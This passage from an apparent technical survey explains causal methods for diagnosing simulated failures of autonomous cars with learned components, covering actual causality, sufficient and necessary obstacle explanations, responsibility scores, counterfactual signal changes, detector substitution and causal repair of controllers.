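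A rule can also use only features that are in the scene description. In the junction scenario, the game placed pedestrians near the camera although the Scenic program contained none. The detector often mistook them for cars, and the game offered no way to remove them or record their positions. Kim and colleagues suspect that this is why anchors did no better than decision trees there. It may also help explain why the best rule raised the failure rate only to 44.9%. If pedestrians caused many of the failures, no combination of weather, time and distance could have predicted those failures well.

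SEDE had the same problem with one cluster of real photographs, for which it could not generate any failing images. The team thinks the cause may have been jewellery, which the simulator cannot draw. HUDD had still grouped those photographs, because clustering by heatmap doesn't depend on a list of named parameters, so an engineer could look at them and notice the earrings. Failures that no rule covers are therefore worth inspecting. Two scenes with nearly identical descriptions but different verdicts also suggest a missing parameter, if each verdict is repeatable.

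The opposite mistake is to include an irrelevant condition in a rule. The rule for the merging cars requires that it be before 8:00, which makes sense because the sun is rising straight ahead, but also that the third car not be too red. The colour condition may reflect a real weakness of the detector or a coincidence in the 950 images. An engineer could check by generating another 500 images that meet all the conditions except the one on colour. If the failure rate stays near 83%, the colour was irrelevant.

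## What in a single scene caused the failure?

A rule about many runs doesn't identify the cause of any one crash. A simple test is to change one thing in the scene and rerun the simulation to see whether the car still crashes, but this gives the wrong answer when something else would have caused the crash anyway.

### When "but for" fails

The method is based on what lawyers call the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses two well-known kinds of case that the test handles badly.

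An outcome is overdetermined when either of two things would have been enough to produce it. For example, if lightning strikes a dry forest while an arsonist drops a match, and either would have burned the forest down, then removing just one would not have prevented the fire, so neither passes the test. The same problem arises in the car-following scene if low sun and fog would each have hidden the lead car from the detector. The car still crashes if an engineer only clears the fog or only raises the sun, so testing one change at a time would wrongly suggest that visibility had nothing to do with the crash.

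In preemption, one event causes the outcome, but another would have caused it otherwise. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so her throw fails the test even though her rock shattered it. Similarly, a car might leave its lane and hit cone A, when it would otherwise have hit cone B a metre further on.

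Actual causality, the theory that Halpern developed with Judea Pearl, handles both cases by describing the situation as variables linked by equations. For the sun and the fog, these could be:

$$missed = sun \vee fog, \qquad crash = missed$$

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, ignoring its usual equation, and recomputes everything that depends on it. Setting $missed$ to "false", for instance, is like giving the planner the lead car's true position whatever the weather. In Halpern's 2015 version of the theory, a set of facts $X = x$ is an actual cause of an outcome $\varphi$ if three conditions hold:

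1. The facts and the outcome both occurred.
2. Some other values $x'$ would have prevented the outcome, if necessary with some other facts $W$ fixed at the values $w$ that they actually had: $[X \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow w]\,\neg\varphi$.
3. No smaller set of the facts meets the first two conditions.

The cause of the foggy crash is the low sun and the fog together, because preventing the crash requires changing both. Halpern calls each one part of a cause. If the detector failed only when both were present, each would be a cause by itself.

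For the cones, the second condition lets the engineer hold fixed the fact that the car did not hit B. Removing A then prevents the crash, so A is a cause. Removing B makes no difference, whatever else the engineer holds fixed, because the car hit A. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that this is the right definition, and that the best one can do is show that a definition is useful.

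No simulator can run the cone test as described, because the car would have to drive through the place where B is standing without hitting B. Chockler and Halpern raise a similar worry about the rock-throwing example in *Responsibility and Blame*, because the test requires Billy to throw and miss even though his aim is perfect in the story.

### Removing obstacles from the track

Elimelech and colleagues adapted the theory so that a simulator can carry out every intervention. Their test car drives round a track in LiteRacer, a lightweight open-source simulator. A neural network steers the car past circular obstacles using a laser scan of the track ahead. The causal model has one binary variable for each obstacle, where 1 leaves the obstacle in place and 0 removes it. The outcome variable is 1 if the run ends in the same failure as the original run.

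The causal model contains only the obstacles and the outcome, and it treats the sensor, the network and the physics between them as a black box. Halpern's definition of actual causality requires that variables not feed back on one another, but a car in a closed loop has feedback at every step. The black box avoids this problem by keeping the feedback out of the model's variables. Researchers have also applied actual causality inside a learned controller to repair it.

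The alternative is to model the individual steps. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement* (2024) represents an execution as a transition system, which describes how a system moves from state to state, and uses a solver to search for a cause. This keeps more detail about how the failure developed. But deciding actual causality is DP-complete, which makes it at least as hard as NP-complete problems, and a large neural network would make the solver's problem much larger.

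Write $O(S)$ for the outcome when only the obstacles in the set $S$ are on the track. A set $S$ is a sufficient explanation if

$$O(S) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad O(S') = 0 \text{ for every strict subset } S' \subset S$$

These obstacles reproduce the crash on an otherwise empty track, but no smaller subset of them does. Delta debugging applies the same idea to software by repeatedly shrinking a failing test while preserving the failure.

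### From images to driving

Researchers had previously used the approach mainly to explain image classifiers, by blacking out pixels and checking whether the classifier gave the same answer. Elimelech and colleagues identify three differences from image classification that would lead to wrong explanations if the method were copied unchanged.

Elimelech and colleagues distinguish elements, such as obstacles, which can be removed from a scene, from parameters, such as the track's curve and width, which must always have some value. The method keeps every parameter at its original value, so the track's shape is an unstated part of every explanation. The sun's height would also be a parameter, so the obstacle model cannot test whether low sun caused the car-following failure. An engineer could add a variable that swaps the low sun for a high one, but the answer might then depend on the height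 chosen.

A classifier receives its whole image at once, whereas a car meets obstacles one by one. If the car crashes early, the obstacles at the far end of the track cannot have contributed, because the car never sensed them. The method can therefore include only obstacles the car observed in an explanation. It must still account for the others, because a car that no longer crashes early may reach them and hit one.

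The third difference is that a classifier's output comes from a fixed list of classes, while a path is continuous and changes slightly with almost any change to the scene. If "the same outcome" meant exactly the same path, nothing smaller than the full scene would reproduce it. Elimelech and colleagues therefore compare only the type of failure, such as which obstacle the car hit.

Classifying failures by type also solves the problem of the two cones. Without cone A, the car hits cone B, which counts as a different failure. Cone A therefore passes the ordinary but-for test as a cause of the original failure, so there is no need to simulate the car driving through a cone.

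### Reproducing a crash and avoiding it

A sufficient explanation shows how to make the crash happen again, but removing it doesn't necessarily prevent the crash, since another set of obstacles may be enough too. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, therefore define a second kind of explanation that starts from the full scene. If $V$ is the set of all obstacles, a set $N$ is a necessary explanation if

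$$O(V \setminus N) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad O(V \setminus N') = 1 \text{ for every strict subset } N' \subset N$$

Removing all of these obstacles changes the outcome, but removing only some of them does not, which matches Halpern's definition of an actual cause. Removing one obstacle doesn't move any other, so there are no further facts to hold fixed.

In one of the paper's scenes, the car crashes into obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are a sufficient explanation, and so are 1, 5 and 6. Suppose that there are no other sufficient explanations, and that adding obstacles never removes the crash. The crash then happens exactly when at least one of the two sets is on the track:

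$$crash = o_5 \wedge o_6 \wedge (o_1 \vee o_3)$$

| Obstacles removed | Sufficient set still on the track | Same crash? |
|---|---|---|
| none | {3, 5, 6} and {1, 5, 6} | yes |
| 1 | {3, 5, 6} | yes |
| 3 | {1, 5, 6} | yes |
| 1 and 3 | none | no |
| 5 | none | no |
| 6 | none | no |

The necessary explanations are {5}, {6} and {1, 3}. Obstacles 1 and 3 overdetermine the crash, since it needs only one of them. Removing one obstacle at a time would therefore make both look irrelevant. Testing the pair alone on the track would also make them look harmless, because they don't reproduce the crash by themselves.

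An engineer could use these sets to form a hypothesis about the controller. For example, obstacles 1 and 3 might both push the car towards the same side, and obstacle 5 might stop it from coming back. The sets narrow down which parts of the recording to watch, but they don't establish that the hypothesis is true.

The explanation {6} is correct but useless, because if the type of failure depends on which obstacle the car hit, removing that obstacle always changes the type. A necessary explanation also guarantees only a *different* outcome, so an engineer who wants a safe run has to check that the new run is safe. Without obstacles 1 and 3, for example, the car may finish the track or crash into obstacle 4, and both outcomes satisfy the definition.

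Each necessary set in the example is a minimal hitting set of the sufficient sets, which means that it shares at least one obstacle with every sufficient set and would no longer do so if any obstacle were removed from it. The reverse also holds, so {3, 5, 6} and {1, 5, 6} are the minimal hitting sets of the necessary sets. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proves the same duality for explanations of machine-learning models, and *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) also uses it. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that collecting the changes that alter a network's output and then calculating their hitting sets is often more efficient than searching directly for the smallest sufficient explanation.

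### Degrees of responsibility

Obstacle 5 seems to matter more than obstacle 1, because removing it is enough by itself. Chockler and Halpern proposed a number for this difference. If at least $N$ other things would have to change before the outcome depended on a given fact, the fact's degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

In their main example, an election won 6–5, each of the six winning voters has a responsibility of 1, because any of them could have changed the result. If the vote is 11–0, five others would have to switch sides before one voter's choice mattered, so each of the 11 voters has a responsibility of 1/6.

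For obstacles, the responsibility formula becomes 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains the obstacle. Obstacles 5 and 6 have a responsibility of 1, obstacles 1 and 3 have 1/2 each, and any obstacle in no necessary explanation has 0. Any defect would be in how the car responds to the obstacles, so responsibility does not measure fault in the debugging sense.

### When an extra obstacle prevents the crash

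Real driving can easily break the condition that adding obstacles never removes a crash, because an extra obstacle can make the car steer earlier, onto a path that may miss everything. Suppose obstacles 3, 5 and 6 cause a crash by themselves. Obstacle 4 makes the car swerve early and get past them, but obstacle 2 blocks that path, and the car crashes into obstacle 6 again. In the full scene, removing obstacle 2 avoids the crash, so {2} is a necessary explanation and obstacle 2 has a responsibility of 1. Yet obstacle 2 belongs to no sufficient explanation, since obstacles 3, 5 and 6 cause a crash without it.

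This seems to happen in simulations. In their paper on continuous inputs, Yaacov and colleagues show a LiteRacer crash whose only sufficient explanation is obstacles 7, 8 and 9. Removing just obstacle 0 or just obstacle 5 also avoids the crash, even though 7, 8 and 9 remain. The other obstacles left in the scene must therefore be preventing a crash that 7, 8 and 9 would cause without them.

In the six-obstacle example, removing 5, or 6, or both 1 and 3 would still prevent the crash without the condition, because every set of obstacles that reproduces the crash contains a sufficient explanation, and each of these removals takes an obstacle out of both sufficient explanations. But other removals, such as removing obstacle 1 alone, might also prevent the crash, and the hitting sets would not include them. The engineer therefore has to find necessary explanations by simulation instead of calculating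 them from the sufficient ones.

The studies of machine-learning models don't have this problem because they use a stronger definition, in which a set of features is sufficient if it guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set of obstacles only has to cause the crash when the others are absent. Yaacov and colleagues suggest generating more failures by keeping a sufficient set in place and varying everything else. This is a sensible way to look for failures, but each new scene still needs a run to confirm that the car crashes.

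### Searching for an explanation

With 19 obstacles there are $2^{19} = 524{,}288$ possible removals, far too many to simulate. Yaacov and colleagues use estimated responsibilities to decide which to try first:

1. Simulate a number of random removals, 50 in the tests, using only obstacles that the car observed and that the engineer allows to change.
2. Keep the removals that change the outcome, and discard any that contain a smaller one that also does.
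3. Give each obstacle a score of 1 divided by the size of the smallest remaining set that contains it.
4. Remove obstacles from the original scene in order of score, one after another, until the outcome changes.
5. Search the subsets of the removed obstacles for a minimal set that still changes it.

Suppose that in the six-obstacle scene, with obstacle 6 fixed, the successful random removals were {1, 3}, {1, 3, 4} and {2, 5}. The algorithm discards {1, 3, 4} and gives obstacles 1, 2, 3 and 5 a score of 1/2 each. If it removes them in numerical order, the crash disappears after the third removal, and the search of the subsets returns {1, 3}. This is a valid necessary explanation, but {5} is a smaller one, which the algorithm missed because the sample never removed obstacle 5 alone.

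Poor scores can slow the search but can't make the answer invalid, as long as removing all the removable obstacles changes the outcome. Yaacov and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because a car should not crash on an empty track. The assumption is less obvious when the engineer keeps the obstacle that the car hit, as they did in their tests, because the car might hit that obstacle even with all the others removed.

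The method also assumes that the same scene always gives the same result, which isn't true of every simulator. Suppose a scene passes 10% of the time for reasons unrelated to the obstacles. Of 50 removals that have no effect, about five will then appear to avoid the crash. A single chance pass without obstacle 4 would give that obstacle a score of 1, and the second step would then discard every larger set containing it, including any genuine causes. An engineer whose scene gives inconsistent results would have to repeat each run several times.

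Elimelech and colleagues had already used the same kind of ranking to find sufficient explanations. They tested it on 32 LiteRacer crashes, eight for each number of obstacles. The smallest explanations had a median size of two obstacles in the scenes with six, and three in the scenes with 15, so they narrow things down considerably. The table gives the median number of simulation runs:

| Obstacles | Exhaustive search | Guided search, 100 samples | Guided search, 200 samples |
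|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 137 | 237 |
| 9 | 192 | 177 | 342 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 621 | 335 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 1,261 | 399 |

For small scenes, exhaustive search takes fewer simulation runs than guided search. With 15 obstacles, guided search needed about a third as many runs as exhaustive search when it used 200 samples, but slightly more when it used 100. Skipping the final minimisation reduced the number of runs to about 109 with 100 samples, but the explanations then included a median of 9.5 of the 15 obstacles, which hardly narrows down the cause.

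Yaacov and colleagues ran larger tests of necessary explanations, using 12 track configurations in LiteRacer and three in MetaDrive, a more detailed driving simulator. Each simulator had its own neural controller. They generated 100 failures per configuration, 20 for each number of obstacles from 15 to 19, and used only failures in which the car had observed every obstacle. The exhaustive search tried small removals first and stopped at the first success.

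The guided search needed fewer runs than the exhaustive search in all 75 combinations of track and obstacle count. The reduction ranged from 22% to 78% in LiteRacer and from 5% to 28% in MetaDrive. On the curved MetaDrive track with 19 obstacles, the exhaustive search took 340 runs and the guided search took 324, including 50 for the ranking. The hardest setting, a short and narrow LiteRacer track with 19 obstacles, still took 2,305 runs. That is practical in a lightweight simulator but would be slow in one that needs minutes per run.

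### Changing a signal

Obstacles are either present or absent, but many inputs are signals, such as a driver's throttle or the lead car's acceleration, and removing a throttle signal makes little sense. Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026), in *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging*, present DeCaF, a tool that looks for a small change to a failing test's signals that makes the test pass. It works in these steps:

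1. **Control points.** The tool represents each signal by a few values at equal intervals and keeps the signal constant between them. Seven numbers can describe 50 seconds of throttle.
2. **Tests.** A search guided by robustness generates inputs, and the simulator labels each one as a pass or a fail.
3. **Surrogate model.** A learning program trains a fast model to predict the verdict from the control points. The paper calls this a causal model, but it learns correlations, and the tool uses it only to guide the search.
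4. **Counterfactual search.** For each failing test, the tool looks for a nearby input that the surrogate predicts will pass.
5. **Replay.** The simulator runs the altered test, and its robustness decides whether the counterfactual is valid.
6. **Assertions.** A decision-tree method summarises up to seven counterfactuals for the failing test as conditions on the signals.

Each assertion describes changes that would make one failed test pass, although it looks like the rules that other tools mine from many runs. In the paper's example, a cruise-control model must stay at least 50 m behind the lead car, and the assertion is that the lead car's acceleration should be at least −0.5 during the first five seconds. An engineer can learn from this that the failure depended on early braking by the lead car, but not whether the controller could have handled that braking.

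Another example involves an automatic transmission whose engine speed exceeds 4,750 revolutions per minute within the first ten seconds. DeCaF's counterfactual changes two throttle values and one brake value, and the assertion has a condition for each:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&throttle \le 54.5 \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } 7.1\text{ s}\\
&throttle \le 59.3 \text{ from } 35.7 \text{ to } 42.5\text{ s}\\
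&brake \ge 212.3 \text{ from } 16.7 \text{ to } 33.3\text{ s}
\end{aligned}
$$

If the requirement covers only those ten seconds, as the description suggests, the last two conditions can't have helped, because what the driver does at 17 or 36 s can't affect the engine speed before 10 s. Replay in the simulator confirms that the three changes together work, but not that each is needed.

Ghazal and colleagues tested this separately. To measure necessity, they restored one input signal at a time to its failing values and checked whether the failure came back. To measure sufficiency, they kept the changed control points, gave the others 50 sets of random values, and counted how many of the tests passed. They also drew new values for the changed control points from within each assertion's limits to see how often the system then passed. The experiments used 402 failing inputs and six combinations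 of search method and surrogate. These are the average results for the two combinations with the highest success rates:

| | Nearest neighbour with M5 model tree | Genetic algorithm with random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Failing tests with a valid counterfactual | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Necessity | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Sufficiency | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Passing tests within the assertion's limits | 0.71 | 0.69 |

The first combination repairs the most tests but explains them less well. It looks up the most similar passing tests among those already generated, so its counterfactuals can differ from the failing test in many places. On two of the three systems, they changed every control point. Such a counterfactual shows only that another test passes, which the engineer probably already knew. Changing every point also left nothing to randomise, so the sufficiency score of 0.88 comes from the third system alone,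 where the necessity score was only 0.13.

The success assertions are also less safe than their name suggests, since roughly three in ten of the new tests within their limits still failed. Ghazal and colleagues recommend looking at the underlying counterfactuals when this happens.

All three systems are conventional Simulink benchmarks: the automatic transmission, the cruise control, and a line of five cars, each following the one ahead. None has a neural network that interprets images or steers. DeCaF needs only inputs and verdicts, so it could run on a system with a learned component, but these results don't show how well it would work on one.

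### Nearby scenes in which the car doesn't crash

Yaacov and colleagues ran DeCaF on cars with neural controllers to compare it with their own method. The task was to find a scene close to the failing one but without the original failure. Their method uses a third of its simulation runs to find necessary explanations, and the rest to move only the obstacles in those explanations. A random baseline moves any of the obstacles and keeps the closest scene without the failure.

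With 400 runs per failure, the causal method and the random baseline both succeeded on all the LiteRacer crashes, while DeCaF missed some, so success rates in that simulator give no reason to prefer causal analysis to random changes. In MetaDrive, which was harder, the causal method succeeded in 70% of cases on the straight track with 19 obstacles and only 100 runs, compared with 30% for the random baseline and 25% for DeCaF. Each of these figures comes from 20 crashes, so one crash changes it by five percentage points.

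The causal method's clearer advantage is that it changes the scene less. Among crashes for which all three methods succeeded, it produced the scenes closest to the originals in 74 of the 75 settings. On the short, narrow sinusoidal track with 19 obstacles, its average distance from the original scene was 0.42, compared with 0.67 for DeCaF and 1.03 for random changes. Smaller changes help with debugging because an engineer comparing a crash with a safe run has fewer differences to consider.

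### Moving obstacles instead of removing them

Removing an obstacle is a drastic change. If the car clips the edge of a cone, moving the cone by a few centimetres would also have prevented the crash, and that small distance is informative. In the paper on continuous inputs, Yaacov and colleagues replace each yes-or-no variable with the obstacle's coordinates and a special value for "absent". They also redefine a cause so that it has to be minimal in the distance between the original scene and the altered one, as well as in which obstacles change. The responsibility of an obstacle becomes

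$$\frac{1}{1+d}$$

where $d$ is the distance to the closest scene that changes the outcome and in which that obstacle's change is part of the cause. An obstacle that only has to move slightly has a responsibility close to 1. The paper describes the older definition as the special case in which the distance counts the changed variables. Strictly, the new formula then gives 1/2 where the old one gives 1, though the ranking stays the same.

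The crash with obstacles 7, 8 and 9 shows why the extra detail helps. Under the older definition, five obstacles tie for first place. The distance-weighted values, which the team estimated from 200 random changes, separate them:

| Obstacle | 0 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility, removal only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Responsibility, distance-weighted | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

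The three obstacles with the highest values are the same three that make up the sufficient explanation. Inverting the formula gives a distance of about 0.11 for the closest successful change involving obstacle 8, and about 1.8 for the closest involving obstacle 0.

The team used the distance-weighted ranking to search for sufficient explanations on the same 15 types of track, now with 10 to 14 obstacles. The search consistently needed fewer simulation runs than with the removal-only ranking. The team also calculated every sufficient explanation for each crash and scored both rankings on how early they placed the obstacles in those explanations, with higher scores being better. The distance-weighted ranking scored higher in 74 of 75 settings and tied in the other. On the short, narrow sinusoidal track with 12 obstacles, it scored 0.45, compared with 0.10 for the removal-only ranking.

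The ranking depends on how distance is measured. The team tried two measures and found much the same advantage with both, but both measures use coordinates scaled from 0 to 1 across the track and along it. A shift of 0.1 might be less than a metre across a road but 20 m along it, and Euclidean distance treats the two as equal. If an engineer measured both directions in metres, different obstacles could rank highest in the same simulations.

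## Is the learned component to blame?

Removing obstacles shows which parts of a scene a crash depended on, but not which parts of the car's software. To find out whether the neural network was at fault, an engineer can keep the scene the same and replace the network. A simulator has the exact position of every object, so in the car-following run it can send the planner the true gap instead of the detector's estimate. If the car then stays more than 2 m behind the lead car, the failure depended on the detector's errors.

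### Replacing the detector with the truth

The simulator has to calculate the true gap as the new run unfolds, because a recording from the failed run would be wrong as soon as the car braked earlier than before. The engineer can also correct the detector for only part of the run. Suppose this gives the following results:

| When the planner receives the true gap | Smallest gap (m) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
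| Never | 1.5 | fail |
| Throughout the run | 6.0 | pass |
| Only from 0.5 to 1.5 s | 5.8 | pass |
| At all other times | 1.6 | fail |

The second row shows that the failure depended on the detector. The last two rows trace the failure to the one second when the detector lost the lead car, and show that its other errors hardly mattered. If the scene's outcome varies between identical runs, each row needs several runs.

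If the car still fails when the planner is given the true gap to the lead car, better perception alone would not have prevented the failure. The detector may still be part of the cause, though. Suppose it loses the lead car, and the planner also brakes too late even when it knows the gap. Fixing only one would not prevent the crash, so the engineer would have to fix both.

Substitution is also useful on successful runs. If the detector makes mistakes but the car passes with and without them, the mistakes were harmless in that scene. Occasionally, substituting the true gap might turn a pass into a failure. For example, a detector that underestimates distances makes the car brake early, which can hide a planner that brakes too late. Improving only the detector would then make the car less safe.

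The simulator's information can also be unrealistically good. It includes a pedestrian hidden from every camera behind a parked lorry, and it arrives instantly, while a neural network takes time to process each image. When the substitution prevents a crash, the reason may be the extra visibility or the missing delay. A fairer substitute would report only objects in view, after the same delay as the network.

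### Where a classifier's errors can matter

The substitution test starts from a failed run, but Dreossi and colleagues used the same idea earlier, to find the scenes in which a classifier's errors could cause a crash. Their emergency-braking system has a radar with a range of 30 m. Beyond that range, it relies on a camera and an image classifier to warn of a stationary car ahead. A scene consists of a starting speed of up to 40 mph, a starting distance of up to 60 m, and a picture. The specification requires the distance to stay above zero.

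Their method, compositional falsification, divides the search between the car and the classifier:

1. Replace the classifier with one that is always right, and find the set $U^{+}$ of speeds and distances at which the car avoids a crash.
2. Replace it with one that is always wrong, and find the corresponding set $U^{-}$.
3. Calculate the region of uncertainty, where the car is safe with the first classifier but not with the second: $U_{rou} = U^{+} \setminus U^{-}$.
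4. Search for pictures that match this region and that the real classifier gets wrong.
5. Simulate the whole system on those scenes, and keep the ones that violate the specification.

If the last step finds no violation, the program updates the region and tries again. Dividing the work into these steps makes the search much smaller, because the first two involve only speed and distance, and the fourth runs the classifier without simulating the car.

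The two imaginary classifiers sort every combination of speed and distance into one of four groups:

| Classifier always right | Classifier always wrong | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | The classifier's errors are probably harmless |
| safe | crash | The classifier's answer can decide the outcome |
| crash | crash | Better perception alone would not help |
| crash | safe | The rest of the system responds badly to correct information |

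The first row is qualified with "probably" because a classifier whose output keeps changing can do more harm than one that is always wrong. A car that never detected an obstacle might pass it in the next lane, and one that always detected it might stop, but one that detected it intermittently could begin a lane change and abandon it halfway. For a system that can only brake, the two extremes of always and never detecting the obstacle probably do cover the cases in between.

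For the fourth step, Dreossi and colleagues used AlexNet's weakness with cars in the middle of the road. They chose dim pictures of a car in that position and simulated several candidates from the region:

| Starting speed (mph) | Starting distance (m) | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | −24.60 |
| 27 | 45 | −23.86 |
| 31 | 56 | −24.38 |
| 28 | 50 | +9.93 |
| 24 | 35 | +7.40 |
| 25 | 45 | +7.67 |

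In the last three, which the team calls benign misclassifications, AlexNet misclassified the picture but the car did not crash. A test of the classifier alone would count all six errors equally.

They also moved the stationary car in the second scene to one side of the road, where AlexNet recognised it. The robustness rose from −23.86 to +9.09. In this model, the car's sideways position affects only the picture, so the change isolates the effect of the classifier's output.

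Even so, the crashes may not have depended on AlexNet's error alone. A car travelling at 25 mph can stop within the radar's 30 m range by braking at about 2 m/s², which is fairly gentle. If the first car in the table was still travelling at roughly 25 mph when the radar picked up the obstacle, a firmer response to the radar would probably also have prevented that crash. The substitution test shows that correct perception would have been enough to prevent the crashes, but not that the network is the best thing to repair.

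The clearest case of a misleading error involved a second classifier, Inception-v3, which misclassified a picture of a car 4.88 m away. At that distance the braking system uses the radar and ignores the classifier. The car using this system crashed from any starting speed between 4 and 40 mph, as it did with a perfect classifier. An engineer who saw both the misclassification and the crash could easily have blamed the classifier.

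In the team's other example, braking depended solely on the camera's network, which had to recognise cows. The network classified 95% of its validation images correctly, but most of the misclassified images that the team tried in the simulator led to a collision. How much an error matters therefore depends heavily on whether another sensor can make up for it.

### When there is no right answer to substitute

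The simulator can supply the correct output for a perception network, but a controller usually has no single correct output, since many sequences of steering and braking commands would keep a car safe. The nearest equivalent is to substitute a controller that the engineer trusts.

*Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2025) collects eight Simulink models, including cruise control, lane keeping and a rocket landing. Each comes in two versions, one with a conventional controller and one with a neural network trained by trial and error. If the conventional version passes a scene that the learned version fails, the scene can be passed, and the learned controller could have done better. If both fail, the scene may be impossible to pass, or both controllers may handle it poorly.

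Swapping one version for the other can change more than the controller's decisions. Yusuf and Gaaloul found that the learned versions had on average 25.7% more core blocks and 20.5% more connections between blocks, so some of the difference in outcome may come from the surrounding parts.

### Searching for a better controller

Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, avoid the need for a trusted controller. They look for any change in the controller's behaviour that would have made the failed run succeed, and then try to make that change as small as possible. They never look inside the network, and need only the command it gives for each input:

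1. **Tabulate the behaviour.** The program divides the possible inputs and outputs into cells and records which output cell the controller chooses for each input cell. It keeps halving the cells until each input cell leads to a single output cell, and until a controller that follows the table gets the same verdict as the original.
2. **Build a causal model.** The entries in the table become the variables, and the simulator determines how the outcome depends on them.
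3. **Search for a success.** The program fills in the whole table at random, simulates the result, and repeats this until a run satisfies the specification.
4. **Shrink the change.** Starting from the successful table, the program moves the entries back towards their original values one step at a time. It keeps each step if the run still passes.

The second step takes some care. If each input cell had one variable, changing a command slightly and changing it drastically would both count as one altered fact, so the theory would have no reason to prefer the slight change. Lu and colleagues instead use a series of yes-or-no statements for each input cell $X_i$:

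$$u_{ik}:\quad \text{for inputs in } X_i, \text{ the output is at least the lower limit of bin } k$$

Raising a command from bin 4 to bin 6 makes two more of these statements true, and raising it to bin 10 makes six more true. The minimal set of altered facts in Halpern and Pearl's definition then corresponds to a small change in the commands. (A controller with several outputs has a separate series of statements for each.)

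The team tested the method on mountain car, a standard exercise for learned controllers. A car with a weak engine starts at rest in a valley and has to reach a point on the right-hand hill before step 110. The engine can't push it straight up, so it must first climb the left-hand hill to gain speed. The specification is

$$\mathbf{F}_{t<110}(pos \ge 0.45)$$

The controller was a small neural network that set the engine's force from the car's position and velocity. It failed from the usual starting position. The program divided position into 18 intervals and velocity into 14, giving 252 input cells, and divided force into 20 output cells. The random search found three successful tables, and all three still brought the car to its goal in time after shrinking.

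The first of the shrunken tables differed from the original controller in 153 of the 252 cells. Lu and colleagues conclude that the controller's commands in those 153 cells caused the failure. Shrinking the change took 1,231 simulation steps and about two and a half hours. A version based on binary search took 880 steps and 83 minutes.

### A cause that is too large

The set of 153 cells can't be minimal. The car has to reach its goal before step 110, so a successful run consults the controller at most 109 times and uses at most 109 cells. The engineer could restore the original commands in at least 44 of the 153 cells without affecting the run.

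This conflicts with a theorem in the paper, which states that the remaining differences always form an actual cause and are therefore minimal. The printed algorithm tries to undo each difference only once. A difference that was necessary for the run at that point may become unnecessary after further changes send the car through other cells. Lu and colleagues rule out a smaller set in their proof by arguing that the random search would have returned it instead, but a random search is not biased toward small changes.

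The program could easily fix part of this by restoring every cell that the successful run never visits, then repeating the shrinking until nothing more changes. Even then, the set might not be minimal, because two changes can cancel each other out. Undoing either one alone might make the run fail, while undoing both would let it pass.

### What a success or a failed search shows

If the search succeeds, the new table is guaranteed to make this run pass, because the program has simulated the run with that table. The guarantee covers only one starting position, and Lu and colleagues point out that the repaired controller may violate the specification from others.

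A success also doesn't show that the original controller was defective, because a good enough controller can compensate for many faults elsewhere. If a car's brakes are too weak, for example, a controller that brakes earlier will prevent the crash. The search would then report the controller's late braking as a cause. That is correct in Halpern and Pearl's sense, but most engineers would blame the brakes.

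If the search fails, the program makes a statistical claim. Suppose it has tried $N$ random tables and none has worked. With confidence $1-\alpha$, the share of all tables that would work is then at most $p$, provided that

$$N \ge \left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right) z^2$$

where $z$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $1-\alpha/2$. For 95% confidence that fewer than one table in 1,000 would work, $z$ is about 1.96 and the program needs 3,838 failures in a row.

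This is a weak guarantee because there are so many possible controllers. With 252 input cells and 20 possible outputs for each, there are $20^{252}$ tables, or about $10^{328}$. If one in 1,000 of these worked, there would still be about $10^{325}$ working controllers. Random sampling should also rarely find good controllers even when they exist, because most random tables give unrelated commands in neighbouring cells, while competent controllers tend to give similar ones. Lu and colleagues write in their abstract that a failed search gives high confidence that the learned component did not cause the violation. The calculation doesn't support this claim, and they acknowledge later in the paper that a tiny share of such a large space can still contain many solutions.

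### The assumptions behind causal repair

The method assumes that the same controller in the same scene always produces the same run. If a scene sometimes passes by chance, the random search may stop at a table that does not pass reliably. The shrinking stage can make similar mistakes hundreds of times, since it accepts or rejects each step based on one simulation. Repeating each simulation five times would help, but it would have increased the running time from two and a half hours to about twelve.

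It also assumes an exact simulator, and shrinking makes this assumption more important. The program keeps moving the table towards the failing controller until another step would break the specification. The final run may therefore barely pass, and a small error in the simulated physics could make the same controller fail in reality. Lu and colleagues assume that slight changes to the original controller don't change the verdict, but they don't assume this for the repaired one. An engineer who wants a repair rather than an explanation might do better to stop shrinking earlier or to require a positive margin.

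The most serious limit is the number of inputs. Mountain car has two, and even a coarse division produced 252 cells. With ten intervals per input, a controller with six inputs would need a million cells, and one with 20 laser readings would need $10^{20}$. A camera image has far too many inputs to tabulate. The method could suit a small learned controller that receives a few numbers, such as speed and distance. Using it on a driving network would first require describing the images with a few meaningful parameters, as the scene descriptions in a falsifier do, and the table would miss anything those parameters leave out.

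### Looking for suspicious neurons

Another approach is to look for the fault inside the network. Spectrum-based fault localisation, long used on ordinary code, ranks statements by how much more often they run in failing tests than in passing ones. *DeepFault* (2019) applied the same idea to the neurons of an image classifier, treating a neuron as having "run" when its output was high enough.

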